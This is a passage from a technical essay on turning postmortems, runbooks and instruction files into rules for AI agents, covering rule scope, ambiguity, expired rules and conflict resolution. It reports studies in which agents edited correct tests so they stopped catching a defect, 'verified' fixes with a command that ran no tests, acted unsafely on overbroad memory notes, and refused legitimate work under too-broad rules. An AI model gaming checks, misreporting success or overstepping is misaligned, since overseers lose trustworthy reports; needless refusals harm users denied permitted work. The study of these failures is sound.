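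Habib and colleagues call the other 95.7% of outputs faithful, but this includes outputs with minor problems, such as a name that is too general. Only 77.0% had no problems. An overly general name can be serious in a rule for an agent, because "the database" covers much more than "the orders replica". The researchers marked the outputs themselves with help from a language model, though they hid which system had produced each one.

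Checking the format of the rules catches few such errors. In an earlier test of 120 rules deliberately written to name too broad a resource, such as a patient's whole record instead of the medical identifier, structural checks found only 11, and the rest were well formed. Habib and colleagues instead translate each rule back into an English sentence and have a model compare it with the original sentence. Together with a few simple tests, this flagged 10.5% of the 714 sentences for human review and caught 26 of the 31 errors.

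Exporting a correct record to another program can still turn it into a wrong rule. The model dropped a condition in only four sentences, but NIST's Policy Machine, which enforces the rules, can't check conditions. As a result, 98 of the 715 permissions in the first export applied all the time, although the policy granted them only under some condition. The export also turned both "must" and "may" into permissions, so the Policy Machine would not detect a neglected duty.

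### When readers disagree

A rule can differ from someone else's reading without being a misreading. Two people who independently labeled the sentences in Habib and colleagues' data sometimes disagreed even on the type of rule. Their agreement was 0.84 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Models also disagree about what a rule means in a particular case. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) asked five models whether responses in real conversations complied with 56 rules written for AI systems. For two of the rules, the models disagreed in more than 85% of scenarios. Rewriting ambiguous rules reduced the disagreement, as did adding guidance on how to interpret them.

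Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, cite a related finding by Clifford and colleagues, in which different models applying the same set of principles agreed only 73% of the time. Their own method scores a rule by how far readers disagree about concrete cases. Each reader answers two questions about a case, whether the rule permits it and whether the rule prohibits it, because a rule may do neither. If *x* is the average judgment that the rule permits the case, the disagreement is

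4*x*(1 − *x*)

Suppose ten engineers consider whether "leave orders alone until the evening rush is over" permits a migration at 17:30. If all ten give the same clear answer, the score is 0. If nine say yes and one says no, the score is 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36, and an even split gives 1. The rule's overall score is the average over many cases. A team could try this with a handful of difficult cases before giving a rule to an agent. Dong and colleagues also simulated the readers with a language model, and its scores correlated with those from people in the one policy area where they checked.

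A single model's answer hides this kind of disagreement. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a legal dispute over the word "landscaping", where a model presents one meaning as fact and omits the rival readings at issue. An extractor that does this makes a policy decision for the organization without flagging it. Some tools at least follow a fixed policy. ContextCov, for example, turns instruction files into checks and reads ambiguous rules strictly. For a norm record, it seems better to keep both readings until someone with authority chooses one.

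### Eight rules from one incident

Suppose an extractor correctly reads in the orders postmortem that an evening migration locked the orders table and checkout failed. The rule it writes could cover the orders table or all tables, the evening or any hour, and migrations or all writes by operators and agents. Customers' writes are excluded because their purchases write to the orders table all evening. These three choices give eight candidate rules, and the incident fits all of them.

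| Candidate rule | First evidence that removes it |
|---|---|
| 1. Don't migrate orders in the evening | None |
| 2. Don't migrate orders at any hour | A harmless midday migration |
| 3. Don't migrate any table in the evening | The expert's answer |
| 4. Don't migrate any table at any hour | A harmless midday migration |
| 5. Don't write to orders in the evening | The stated reason |
| 6. Don't write to orders at any hour | A harmless midday migration |
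| 7. Don't write to any table in the evening | The stated reason |
| 8. Don't write to any table at any hour | A harmless midday migration |

If the deployment history shows that engineers ran a comparable migration of the orders table at midday without harm or complaint, all four "any hour" rules fail. A migration that locked the table for only a second is weaker evidence, because it may have avoided harm by luck. A midday migration of another table would remove only rules 4 and 8.

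According to the postmortem, the failure happened because the migration locked the table for 11 minutes. Correcting one customer's address doesn't lock the whole table, so this reason doesn't support a ban on all writes. Rules 5 and 7 can be discarded too, which leaves rules 1 and 3. An engineer can choose between them by answering one question, such as whether it would have been fine to migrate the staff holidays table at 18:40. If the answer is yes, only rule 1 remains.

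A second failed evening migration of the orders table would not have ruled out any of the eight. Examples of harmless actions and explicit permissions narrow a rule, but postmortems mostly record harm. For the same reason, RepoNorm's narrowing step depended on finding filters that contradicted its first hypothesis.

Even rule 1 is probably not quite right. A bulk correction that locks the orders table isn't a migration, but it would also stop checkout. So would locking the payments table, if checkout needs it. The reason behind the rule suggests a ninth candidate: during the evening rush, don't run anything that locks a table checkout uses. An extractor that only compares the eight candidates would miss it, so the extractor should look for the reason behind a rule before deciding the rule's scope.

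The postmortem's wording is a weak guide to which rule is right. "We normally leave orders alone until the evening rush is over" mentions orders and the evening, which favors rules 1 and 5, but the writer may have mentioned orders only because the incident involved that table. Taken literally, "leave orders alone" favors rule 5, which forbids harmless corrections. A model can also base a rule on whatever the report makes prominent, as Zalando's models did when they identified the wrong data store as the cause.

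Real incidents leave more than three choices open. If it is also unclear whether the rule applies at weekends and whether it covers the test system, the eight candidate rules become 32. A well-chosen yes-or-no question can remove half of them. All eight original candidates forbid an evening migration of the orders table, so an agent can follow that prohibition while someone settles the rest.

### Lessons that agents write for themselves

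Many agents now keep notes between sessions, and models readily record the broad version of a lesson in them. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, had agents do small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, a scripted user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me." The agent then wrote a note for future sessions. One note recorded that the user didn't want to confirm actions such as deletions, and ended with "Just proceed."

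Of 599 such notes, 93.0% were broader than the user's instruction. In new sessions with simulated high-stakes tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took unsafe actions without asking in about 80% of runs with its note and in under 1% without one. Claude Fable 5, the strongest model in the experiment, did so in about 5% of runs with a note. Every note came from a coding chore, but the tasks included everyday matters such as housing and legal affairs.

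Better wording would solve only part of this problem. Liang and colleagues distinguish between an agent that writes too broad a note and one that applies a note beyond its stated scope. When Sonnet 4.6 received the original conversation instead of its note, it still acted unsafely in about a third of runs, even though the conversation showed that the user was talking about a minor chore.

A second experiment is closer to ordinary operational rules. Agents repaired 20 outdated tests for correct code that they could not change. Their notes often contained a procedure such as "when a test disagrees, update the test", which was right for those repairs. Later, the agents encountered correct tests that failed because the code was broken. In one case, a permission check gave unknown roles an administrator's rights. In 33 of 60 runs across five models, agents with notes altered the test so that it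 no longer detected this defect. Agents without notes did so in none of 15 runs.

Chance can also produce a bad lesson. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave models a log of two tools, one clearly more reliable than the other, and a single run in which the better tool had failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run, and a new session of the same model then read the lesson and the full log before choosing a tool. Across 11 models, the new session chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases, compared with 0.4% with an irrelevant note. Five of the models showed little or no effect. When the instructions for writing the lesson allowed the model to answer that nothing needed to change, the rate fell to 3.1%. Postmortem templates could include the same option, because people usually supply a preventive action when a template requires one.

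A lesson that works on similar tasks may still be too broad. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested lessons on cases where they should help and on look-alike cases where they shouldn't apply. In one run, their system rejected 101 of 380 candidate lessons because they did harm elsewhere, even though they helped enough on the intended cases. Broad lessons did the most harm, and the system could save some of them by narrowing their conditions. When the system used the look-alike cases, 3.6% of the lessons it kept were harmful, compared with 10.6% when it didn't.

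Repeated rewriting can also remove a rule's conditions. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve every time and had it revise its lessons after each one, with the correct solutions available. Its accuracy on the same puzzles fell to just over half, partly because each revision could remove the conditions under which a lesson applied. Agents that kept the original records did better than those that had to turn every experience into a lesson. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) likewise recommends keeping failed runs as evidence, so that an agent can check the basis of a lesson before using it. For an organization, this means linking each rule to its postmortem and rereading the postmortem, not the current rule, before revising the rule.

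### Why exceptions seldom reach the page

An extractor can preserve every exception in a document and still produce too broad a rule, because people leave most exceptions out of what they write. Safety researchers, notably Erik Hollnagel, distinguish *work as imagined*, which is how managers and procedure writers expect a job to go, from *work as done*, which is how people do it under changing conditions. A runbook describes a fault as its writer imagined it, but the engineer on call may face two faults at once, or a replica that someone else is already repairing, and will adapt the steps.

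Successful exceptions to a rule are rarely recorded. If an engineer skips a restart because a backup is running, and nothing goes wrong, there is no incident to report. The engineer may also prefer not to mention it, since on paper a sensible exception looks like a broken rule. Other exceptions are so familiar that nobody thinks to write them down. The written record therefore tends to make rules look more uniform than they are in practice.

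Hale and Borys (2013), in their review *Working to Rule, or Working Safely?*, contrast two views of safety rules. In one, rules are fixed, comprehensive limits that experts impose on workers, and departing from them is bad behavior to suppress. In the other, rules are local guidance that skilled workers develop and adapt, and knowing when to adapt them is a large part of competence. Hale and Borys draw on both views and propose that organizations keep revising their rules together with the people who use them.

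Extraction can unintentionally turn guidance into a limit. Whoever wrote "restart the replica" expected a competent reader who would stop if the instruction made no sense. A program that enforces the same words can't make that judgment, and an agent may not know enough about the organization to make it. An empty exception field in a norm record therefore shows only that no exception appears in the source. To find exceptions, an extractor could ask engineers when they last had a good reason not to follow the rule, which will probably reveal more than asking whether the rule has any.

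### What false blocks cost

One might reply that a rule that is too broad at least errs on the safe side. If an agent puts off a harmless migration until the morning, the shop loses little. Some rules deserve a wide margin for this reason, especially where a mistake would be irreversible. But false blocks have costs of their own:

- An emergency repair may come too late. Suppose a fault starts charging customers twice at 19:00, and the fix requires changes to the orders table. Rule 5 would stop an agent from making them, while rule 1 would not.
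- Postponed changes pile up. When several go out together the next morning, it is harder to tell which one caused a new fault.
- Engineers work around the rule, for example by running the command from their own accounts, where the agent's checks and logs don't apply.
- Engineers switch the rule off, and lose the justified part along with the rest.

The last of these becomes likely when nearly every block is false. Suppose agents make 200 small corrections to orders each evening, and about once a month someone attempts a migration that would lock the table. In a 30-day month, rule 5 blocks 6,000 harmless corrections along with the dangerous migration, while rule 1 blocks only the migration. An engineer who has dismissed thousands of false blocks is unlikely to examine the next one carefully.

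Strictness can also damage an agent's judgment. In another of Liang and colleagues' experiments, users described being hurt by feedback that missed errors, and agents wrote notes about being rigorous. The models claimed to find flaws in at most 4% of sound arguments without the notes, but with them the rate reached 64.5% for Claude Sonnet 5. An agent reviewing code with such a note might reject good changes while appearing careful.

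Denying whatever a system can't check can also cause mistakes. To avoid granting conditional permissions even when their conditions aren't met, Habib and colleagues made a stricter export that leaves these permissions out of the Policy Machine, so that another program has to check them. This changed 23 of 390 test requests from granted to denied. They recommend the strict version, which is reasonable for medical records if the other program exists. Without it, people lose access that the policy gives them.

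Accepting new restrictions on weaker evidence works only if someone notices when a restriction is wrong. If an agent declines a task overnight and moves on to the next, perhaps nobody will complain. When a rule is uncertain, having the agent ask a person is often better than blocking the action outright, as long as the agent doesn't ask about everything. In Liang and colleagues' first experiment, the agents' dangerous notes began with a user who was tired of confirming trivial chores.

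## Rules that have expired and sources that disagree

Before one of several outages on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. This account comes from a public statement in which Amazon disputes press reports about the outages. The company says that no other outage involved AI tools and that none of the outages involved AI-written code. It calls the cause of this one "unrelated to AI", arguing that its systems let an engineering team's mistake spread further than it should have.

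The news reports, which Roytburg (2026) summarizes for Fortune in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, gave AI a larger part. According to the Financial Times, there were four serious incidents in one week, and an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer pattern until someone deleted the line. Another Fortune article (Rogelberg, 2026) cites the same newspaper on a "trend of incidents". Tom's Hardware repeated a claim that senior engineers must now approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon says that claim is false and that the Financial Times has corrected some of its first claims. Amazon does not say which outage the wiki advice contributed to, so there is no good reason to link the advice to the longest one, which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours.

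Amazon has a point about the cause, since an engineer who read the old wiki page directly could have made the same mistake. But a wiki page usually shows when someone last edited it, while advice inferred from the page may come without a date. A rule extracted for an agent also loses that date unless its norm record includes it.

### Three ways a rule expires

Sometimes a rule refers to something that is no longer there. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from pyflow, a program for analyzing Python code. Pyflow's instruction file tells agents to run the tests in a certain folder, but the developers moved those tests elsewhere on July 14, 2026. Following the instruction now produces an error, but the paper's experiment shows that an agent can overlook it.

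A rule can also expire because a later decision replaces it. The software company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building web pages. For the next 13 days, an instruction file for agents still listed the dashboard as using version 18 and told them to skip the newer version's patterns. Xu and Wu found this example in the project's history (*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, 2026).

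An expired rule is hardest to notice when its reason no longer holds but its text still looks current. The shop's engineers avoid migrating the orders table during the evening rush because a migration once locked the table. According to the January 2026 decision record, the shop is moving to a cluster with online schema changes, which should prevent such locks. After the move, the evening rule may be unnecessary, even though the table still exists, the evenings are still busy, and no document withdraws the rule.

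However, the record is worded "We are moving", so the move may not be finished. If an extractor deletes the evening rule on the date of the record, an agent could lock the old table before the new cluster is ready. The norm record therefore needs the date the change takes effect, which may be months after the date of the document.

### Dead references

The simplest test for an expired rule is whether the things it names still exist. *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation* (Tan, Wagner and Treude, 2022) describes a tool called DOCER that applies this test to software documentation. It extracts names that look like code from a document, then compares how often each occurred in the source code when the document was last updated with how often it occurs now. If the count has fallen to zero, the reference is probably outdated.

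In about 1,000 of the most popular projects on GitHub, 3.9% of references were dead, and 28.9% of the projects with usable references had at least one dead reference. These had been out of date for 4.7 years on average. The researchers reported 19 of them to 15 Google projects. Four projects agreed with the reports, four called them false alarms, and seven had not replied. In one false alarm, an installation setting had disappeared from the code, but users with several versions of Python still needed the advice about it.

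*Wait, wasn't that code here before?* (Tan, Wagner and Treude, 2023) describes a later version of the tool, which scans a project's documentation whenever someone submits a pull request. This is a good time to check, because someone who has just renamed something still remembers doing so.

Instruction files for agents have the same problem, though so far on a smaller scale. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, ran DOCER unchanged on the instruction files of 356 repositories. It flagged at least one reference in 23.0% of the repositories, but only 1.27% of the references it could verify. One of the researchers inspected 50 flagged references and confirmed that 32 were dead.

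Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, looked for 41,090 files and folders named in instruction files and could not find 5.3%. After manually reviewing a sample, they estimated that only 2.2% were real errors. Many of the rest were examples, or files that exist only after the program is built. More than half of the real errors were already wrong when first written, so an extractor should check that the files and folders named in a rule exist, whether the rule is new or old.

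A checker can also compare other facts with a repository. The program in Zheng, Zhou and Tan's *When CONTRIBUTING Files Fall Short* (2026) tests eight kinds of claim, including file paths, issue labels, software versions and licenses, and marks each passage as supported, conflicting or unverified. In 94 projects, it marked 37 of 1,537 passages as conflicting, 36 of them correctly. It found an estimated 91.5% of the conflicts in these passages. The one false alarm occurred because the program dropped the exclamation mark from "GFI Claimed!" and then couldn't find the label.

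These are good results for a narrow task. The program keeps passages it has not verified, which is how an outdated list of supported platforms survived in one project. It would not be able to check whether "leave orders alone until the evening rush is over" still applies, because the orders table still exists and the rest of the sentence is not a fact about the repository.

### Comments, status fields and review dates

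Comments can reveal an expired reason because they are next to the code they explain. Suppose a comment in the shop's migration script reads "locks the table, run after the rush", but the command below it now uses the online method. Researchers have built checkers for some narrow forms of this mismatch, such as @tComment, which tests whether Java methods handle missing values and errors as their comments describe. Treude and Baltes suggest trying such checkers on instruction files, but did not test this themselves. A language model could probably spot the mismatch in the migration script, though nobody seems to have measured how reliably models do this for operational rules.

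If a team keeps its decision records up to date, it changes a record's status from "accepted" to "superseded" when a new record replaces it. A program can then follow the links to the latest decision. But these links usually connect decision records only to each other. At the shop, every status field could be correct while the runbook still includes the instruction to restart the replica.

The organizational memory that Kirchdorfer and colleagues propose compares every new rule with the stored ones, whatever document they came from. If two rules conflict, the program either proposes updating or replacing the old one or flags the conflict, and a human expert decides. Their test measured how well agents complied with 11 purchasing rules, but not how many conflicts the comparison found.

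Another common precaution is to give each rule a review date, when its owner must confirm or remove it. The date of the last edit is a poor substitute. The three outdated instructions that Mehtiyev and colleagues studied in depth had survived 2, 4 and 13 later edits of their files. A long period without edits is not a reliable sign that a file is outdated either. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) reports that half of the instruction files in a sample of popular repositories had stayed the same through at least 229 changes to the project, but files that had stayed the same through more changes did not contain more dead references.

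One reason may be that many references go stale soon after they are written. Among references to files or folders whose removal Ghimire and Damian could date, half went stale within 20 days of being written. They followed references for a median of only 1.7 months, so their data underrepresent slow expiry. Still, a yearly review would come far too late for references that expire this quickly.

They also found that people had fixed 61% of the stale references, most often in the same commit that moved the code. The rest were still wrong after a median of 59 days. Reviewing rules when the system changes therefore seems more effective than reviewing them on a schedule. Some tools monitor only the document. *ContextCov* (2026), for example, extracts rules again when someone edits the instruction file, which would not help if the system changed and the file did not. RepoNorm can query a project's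 history, but only in response to a specific doubt about a norm.

### Linking a rule to its reason

If a norm record includes the reason for the rule, someone can test whether that reason still holds. For the evening rule, an engineer could run a typical migration on a copy of the new cluster under evening traffic and see whether checkout still works. If it does, the rule can be dropped, at least for that type of migration, though some other changes may need a lock even with the online method.

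The team may also have had a reason that nobody wrote down. Perhaps the database owner goes home at six, and a migration that failed at seven would have to wait for help. So when the known reason no longer holds, someone should ask the team before deleting the rule.

Most rules don't come with a reason. Ghimire and Damian cite a census of popular GitHub repositories in which 74% of the instructions to agents gave none. An extractor can sometimes recover the reason from the postmortem that led to the rule, which is another argument for keeping a link between the two.

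### Guidelines that nobody follows

A rule can also disagree with what people do. *Do as I Do, Not as I Say* (Elazhary, Storey and colleagues, 2019) compared the contribution guidelines of 53 active GitHub projects with four weeks of recorded activity, and concluded that about 68% of the projects diverged significantly from their guidelines. An equal share had guidelines that describe submitting changes as pull requests, but in 52 of the 53 projects, developers also committed changes directly to the main version of the code. On average, 93% of commits had no link to a pull request.

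The figures probably overstate how often people broke a norm. The researchers linked commits to pull requests through references that developers had written, so a commit without a reference would look like a direct commit even if colleagues had reviewed it. Guidelines may also be meant for outsiders, while core developers work under a different, unwritten norm. In that case, a rule extracted from the guideline is correct but needs a narrower "who is bound" field. The study also found practices that the guidelines didn't mention. For example, people reopened closed pull requests in 68% of projects, and no guideline explained when to do so.

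Rules written for agents can also differ from practice because they describe a change the team is still making. Ghimire and Damian tested 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others, and confirmed that existing code already broke 33 of them (18%) on the day they were written. One rule forbids using a library called MUI because "we are actively removing it". The code used MUI in 132 places when the rule was new and in 74 when the researchers checked again. The old code that still uses MUI is not evidence against the rule.

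A miner that counts uses in existing code would get this wrong, because 132 uses look like a strong convention. Recent changes are a better guide. Of 7,480 later commits to code the rules covered, only 14 added a confirmed breach, although many of the others may have offered no opportunity to break a rule.

When a rule and practice disagree, the rule may have expired, people may be neglecting a rule that still matters, the rule may bind only some of them, or it may be a target for new work. An extractor often can't tell which from the text and the counts, but can usually find out by asking the team one question.

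### Which source agents follow

Agents mostly follow the written rule when existing code contradicts it. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file required one convention and all the existing code used another, such as printing messages to the screen instead of logging them. Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex CLI (running GPT-6 Sol) then added a feature to each project. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%.

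Claude Code mentioned the conflict in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs, but it had usually followed the outdated file anyway. Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 runs. In 20 runs, Codex CLI also rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

Xu and Wu attribute this to the agent software, which passes the file to the model as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output lower priority, so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent. The model therefore follows the file over the code because of how the file reaches it, not because the file is newer or comes from someone with more authority.

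The result reversed when the agents received one more sentence of instruction, to follow the existing code whenever it disagreed with the documentation and to report each inconsistency. The agents then followed the code in 91.4% of choices, reported conflicts in every run and no longer rewrote existing code.

Giving a rule explicit priority can also get agents to depart from existing examples. In *Precedent or Intent?* (2026), agents added code to projects whose six existing examples all did the opposite of what the developers now wanted. Without guidance, the agents produced the desired version in none of 60 attempts. They succeeded in 38 of 60 with a code example of the new approach, and in 59 of 60 with a written rule that explicitly took priority over the existing code.

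So current agents will apply whichever priority someone states, and the hard part is stating the right one. Xu and Wu tested only projects in which the file was out of date. In the project that is removing MUI, their sentence could lead an agent to add another use of the library. A single priority for all conflicts between text and code will be wrong for either expired rules or targets.

Sometimes an agent can see that a rule is wrong, for example when the rule names a folder that no longer exists. Mehtiyev and colleagues had two Claude models fix 22 bugs in pyflow and two other projects, with an outdated instruction either left in place, corrected or removed. Agents acted on an outdated test command in 78 of 80 runs and on an outdated procedure for adding a component in 55 of 80. They never used an outdated file location, because no task required that file.

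The agents still fixed nearly every bug, but they sometimes checked their work with the outdated command, which ran no tests. The system reported success anyway because the agents had shortened the command's output with a second command. In 19 of 40 runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 first "verified" its repair this way. Agents usually found the right folder within a few steps, but none corrected the instruction file in any of the 732 runs, so the next agent would meet the same problem.

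Deleting the instruction worked less well than correcting it. Without the procedure, agents still guessed the old folder in 20 of 80 runs. So when a rule expires, recording what replaced it is better than just deleting it.

### Authority, date and scope

Lawyers have long used three principles to decide between conflicting rules. *Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance* (2024), a review of research on checking business processes against regulations, defines them for compliance rules:

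- The rule from the higher authority wins (*lex superior*).
- The later rule wins (*lex posterior*).
- The more specific rule wins (*lex specialis*).

A lawmaker can also state outright that one rule prevails over another, as *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences* (2012) points out.

A program needs different information to apply each principle. *On resolving conflicts between arguments* (2022) shows that a program can work out which rule is more specific from the rules themselves. Information about dates and authority has to come from outside the rules. Documents usually have dates, but few organizations have written down whether an architect's decision record outranks the on-call team's runbook.

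On the question of restarting the shop's replica, the principles point in different directions.

| Principle | Favors | Why it is doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Higher authority | Perhaps the decision record | Neither document says who may overrule whom |
| Later date | The decision record (2026, against 2023) | The move to the new cluster may not be finished |
| Narrower scope | Perhaps the runbook, which applies only when the lag passes 30 seconds | The decision record may cover only the orders cluster, while "the replica" could be any replica |

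Under a traditional legal maxim, a later general law does not repeal an earlier specific one. If the runbook counts as the more specific document, an agent should keep restarting lagging replicas by hand and leave the others alone. But lag is probably the main reason anyone restarts a replica, so treating the runbook as an exception would leave the new decision with almost no cases to cover. Its author is unlikely to have intended that, so the newer decision should take precedence here.

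It is also possible that neither document is more specific overall. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) gives the example of someone told "You must help cook on Monday" and then "Cooking in the morning is optional." The first sentence is narrower about the act and the second about the time. Under the calculus, the later sentence overrides the earlier one, so helping on Monday morning is optional. The shop's documents are similar if the runbook is narrower about the condition and the decision record is narrower about the system.

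### The replica restart in defeasible logic

Defeasible logic is a way to write rules that normally hold but that other rules can override. In the standard example from *Representation results for defeasible logic*, birds normally fly, but a bird with a broken wing normally doesn't. These two rules contradict each other when a bird has a broken wing, so no conclusion follows about whether it flies. If someone adds that the second rule is superior, it follows that the bird doesn't fly.

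*Enabling Reasoning with LegalRuleML* (2017) combines this logic with obligations in order to reason about contracts. The replica case can take the same form:

r₁: Replica(x) ∧ LagOver30(x) ⇒ O(Restart(x))

r₂: Replica(x) ∧ Managed(x) ⇒ O(¬Restart(x))

r₂ > r₁

The first line is the runbook's rule that an operator normally has to restart x if x is a replica and its lag is over 30 seconds. The second is the decision record, read as a rule that operators normally must not restart x if x is a replica on the managed cluster. The third line explicitly makes r₂ superior to r₁.

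| Replica | Lag | Without the priority | With the priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old server | 45 seconds | Restart | Restart |
| Managed cluster | 45 seconds | No conclusion | Don't restart |
| Managed cluster | 5 seconds | Don't restart | Don't restart |

The first row shows why the priority doesn't make the runbook obsolete at once. While a replica is on the old server, r₂ doesn't apply to it, so the runbook line stands. If the inventory of systems is correct, nobody has to remember to switch off the runbook rule on the day of the move.

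The decision record could also mean that a manual restart is unnecessary but not forbidden. Defeasible logic has a separate device for this, called a defeater, which blocks another rule without establishing anything itself:

r₃: Replica(x) ∧ Managed(x) ⤳ ¬O(Restart(x))

With r₃ in place of r₂, a restart is no longer required on the managed cluster, but it isn't prohibited either. Whoever writes the rule down must choose between the two readings.

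The priorities between rules must not form a circle, which can easily happen if a team settles each conflict by whichever principle seems strongest at the time. Rule A might override B because it is newer, B might override C because it comes from a higher authority, and C might override A because it is more specific. If all three apply at once, the priorities don't determine which one to follow.

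### What a solver finds and what it misses

A priority is useful only if someone has noticed the conflict. With a few hundred rules there are tens of thousands of pairs, too many to compare by hand. A solver is a program that searches for values that make a set of logical statements true together, or proves that none exist. For the replica, the statements could be:

lag > 30 → restart

managed → ¬restart

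A solver given only these two lines will find no conflict, because a lag of 5 seconds on the managed cluster with no restart satisfies both. To expose the conflict, the program has to add "lag > 30" and "managed", which describe a situation where both rules apply. The first rule then makes "restart" true and the second makes it false, so no solution exists. Many solvers also list the statements that caused the failure, so a person can see which rules to compare.

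This method works only if both rules use the same term for the same act. Suppose the decision record had said "Operators no longer reboot secondaries by hand", and the extractor stored the act as "reboot_secondary". The solver would treat "restart" and "reboot_secondary" as unrelated, make the first true and the second false, and report that an agent can obey both rules. Defeasible logic has the same weakness, because it compares only rules with opposite conclusions. Stating that r₂ is superior to r₁ has no effect if the two rules use different terms for the act.

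A shared vocabulary, such as a fixed list from which the extractor must choose every act and system, prevents some of these misses. Preventing others requires knowing how acts are related. "Install security updates within a day" and "never restart the orders database in the evening" share no act, but they conflict if an update arrives with an evening deadline and installing it requires a restart. The 2024 calculus handles conflicts in which one act entails another, but someone first has to tell the program that the update entails a restart. A language model could suggest such links for an engineer to confirm.

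The program has to check separately whether one rule permits what another forbids. If one document says that anyone may restart the test server and another says that nobody may, an agent can satisfy both by never restarting it, so the solver finds no contradiction even though the documents disagree.

### When nothing settles the conflict

Some conflicts will still be unresolved when an agent has to act. The organization can apply the stricter rule, have the agent ask someone, or delay the action until the owner of the rules decides.

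| Policy | Works well when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| The stricter rule wins | One source permits an act and the other forbids or limits it | One source requires what the other forbids |
| The agent asks | Somebody who knows the answer is available | Conflicts are frequent, or the agent doesn't notice them |
| The action waits | Delay costs little | The situation gets worse in the meantime |

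Following the stricter rule is simple and doesn't require a human. If one policy accepts invoice deviations up to €250 and another up to €100, an agent that uses €100 complies with both. This approach doesn't work for the replica, because the runbook requires a restart and the decision record may forbid it, so neither is stricter. Treating inaction as the strict option would be a mistake on the old server, where the lag could keep growing and staff could be working from outdated orders. Always following the stricter rule also makes extraction errors more harmful. In Kirchdorfer and colleagues' test, most of the remaining failures were refusals of legitimate purchases, caused by a rule with too broad a scope. If such a rule took precedence in every conflict, it would override correct rules too.

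Asking a person resolves the conflict properly, but agents can't be relied on to ask. In Xu and Wu's experiment, Claude Code reported conflicts almost every time, but only after writing the code. In Mehtiyev and colleagues' runs, agents acted on an outdated path 133 times and mentioned the problem in their final report 21 times. It would be safer for a program to find conflicts in advance and attach them to the rules, so that an agent has to stop and ask before taking an action that the conflicting rules cover.

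Waiting suits planned work. A migration that is ready at 18:40 can usually run the next morning, by which time the database owner can say whether the evening rule still applies. For faults, waiting is a bad policy unless it has a time limit and a fixed fallback. If a replica is lagging, the agent could page the on-call engineer at once and leave the replica alone for five minutes. If nobody answers, the agent could restart the replica if it runs on the old server, but not if it runs on the managed cluster.

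Whoever answers should also have the answer recorded as an explicit priority, with a name, a date and a reason, so that the next agent doesn't have to ask the same question.

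## Giving agents the rules as text

The simplest way to constrain an agent is to put a rule in its *context*, the text that a language model processes before each step. An instruction file such as AGENTS.md does this at the start of every session. An organization with too many rules for one file can keep them in a searchable collection and retrieve a few for each task. When many teams and agents share the collection, it becomes an organizational memory. In each case the agent can still break a rule, because nothing outside the model enforces it.

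### What instruction files contain

*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li et al., 2025) collected 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 GitHub repositories. The files are short, with a median of 336 to 535 words depending on the coding agent they address. Of the 332 files the researchers labeled by topic, 75.9% covered testing, 70.8% covered implementation details such as code style, and 68.1% covered architecture. Only 14.8% mentioned security, and only 14.5% mentioned performance.

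So most of the content is about changing code rather than running a system. A norm like the shop's, to leave the orders table alone during the evening rush, would be unusual in such a file.

The files also tend to grow. In a sample of 100 later edits, 66 added instructions and only 19 removed any. Expired rules therefore tend to stay in the file and draw the model's attention away from current ones.

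### Whether agents do what the file says

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, looked for the effects of instruction files in real commits by coding agents. Their method had three steps:

1. **Extraction.** A language model found 14,902 candidate instructions in 621 versions of instruction files. It judged 6,552 of them explicit, concrete and checkable from the files in a commit. "Run the linter" fails the last test, because the committed files don't show whether the agent ran it.
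2. **Scripts.** For each instruction, a second model wrote ten candidate checking scripts and ten pairs of invented commits, one obedient and one not. The researchers accepted a script if it judged at least two pairs correctly and another script largely agreed with it. This gave 4,123 instructions a script.
3. **Measurement.** They ran the scripts on 6,541 agent commits, skipping any commit that touched no relevant type of file. Only 2,053 instructions ever met a relevant commit, about one in seven of the original candidates.

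On average, agents complied with an instruction in 59.8% of relevant commits, but few instructions were close to that average. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions every time and never followed 37.3%.

Small samples explain part of this split, since half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant commits, and a quarter had exactly one. But 86.2% of the instructions with at least five relevant commits were still at one extreme or the other.

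Faulty scripts may explain more of it. One of the researchers inspected 94 accepted scripts and found that only 67 correctly implemented their instruction. The most common fault was treating an example in the file, such as a particular filename, as a literal requirement. Such a script will probably report noncompliance whatever the agent does. Other scripts report compliance when a commit contains nothing to check, so the true average could be higher or lower than 59.8%.

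The commits probably come from agents from 2025 or earlier, because the study combines datasets that existed by then. Newer agents mostly followed the instruction files in Xu and Wu's small test projects, but each file stated a simple convention that applied directly to the task, so the results aren't really comparable. In RepoNorm, even the best model met only about half of the contribution norms.

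A compliance rate doesn't show that the rules file caused the behavior. An agent may use the prescribed naming style because that style is common. To find out whether the file made a difference, one needs to compare runs with and without it.

### Whether the files help with the task

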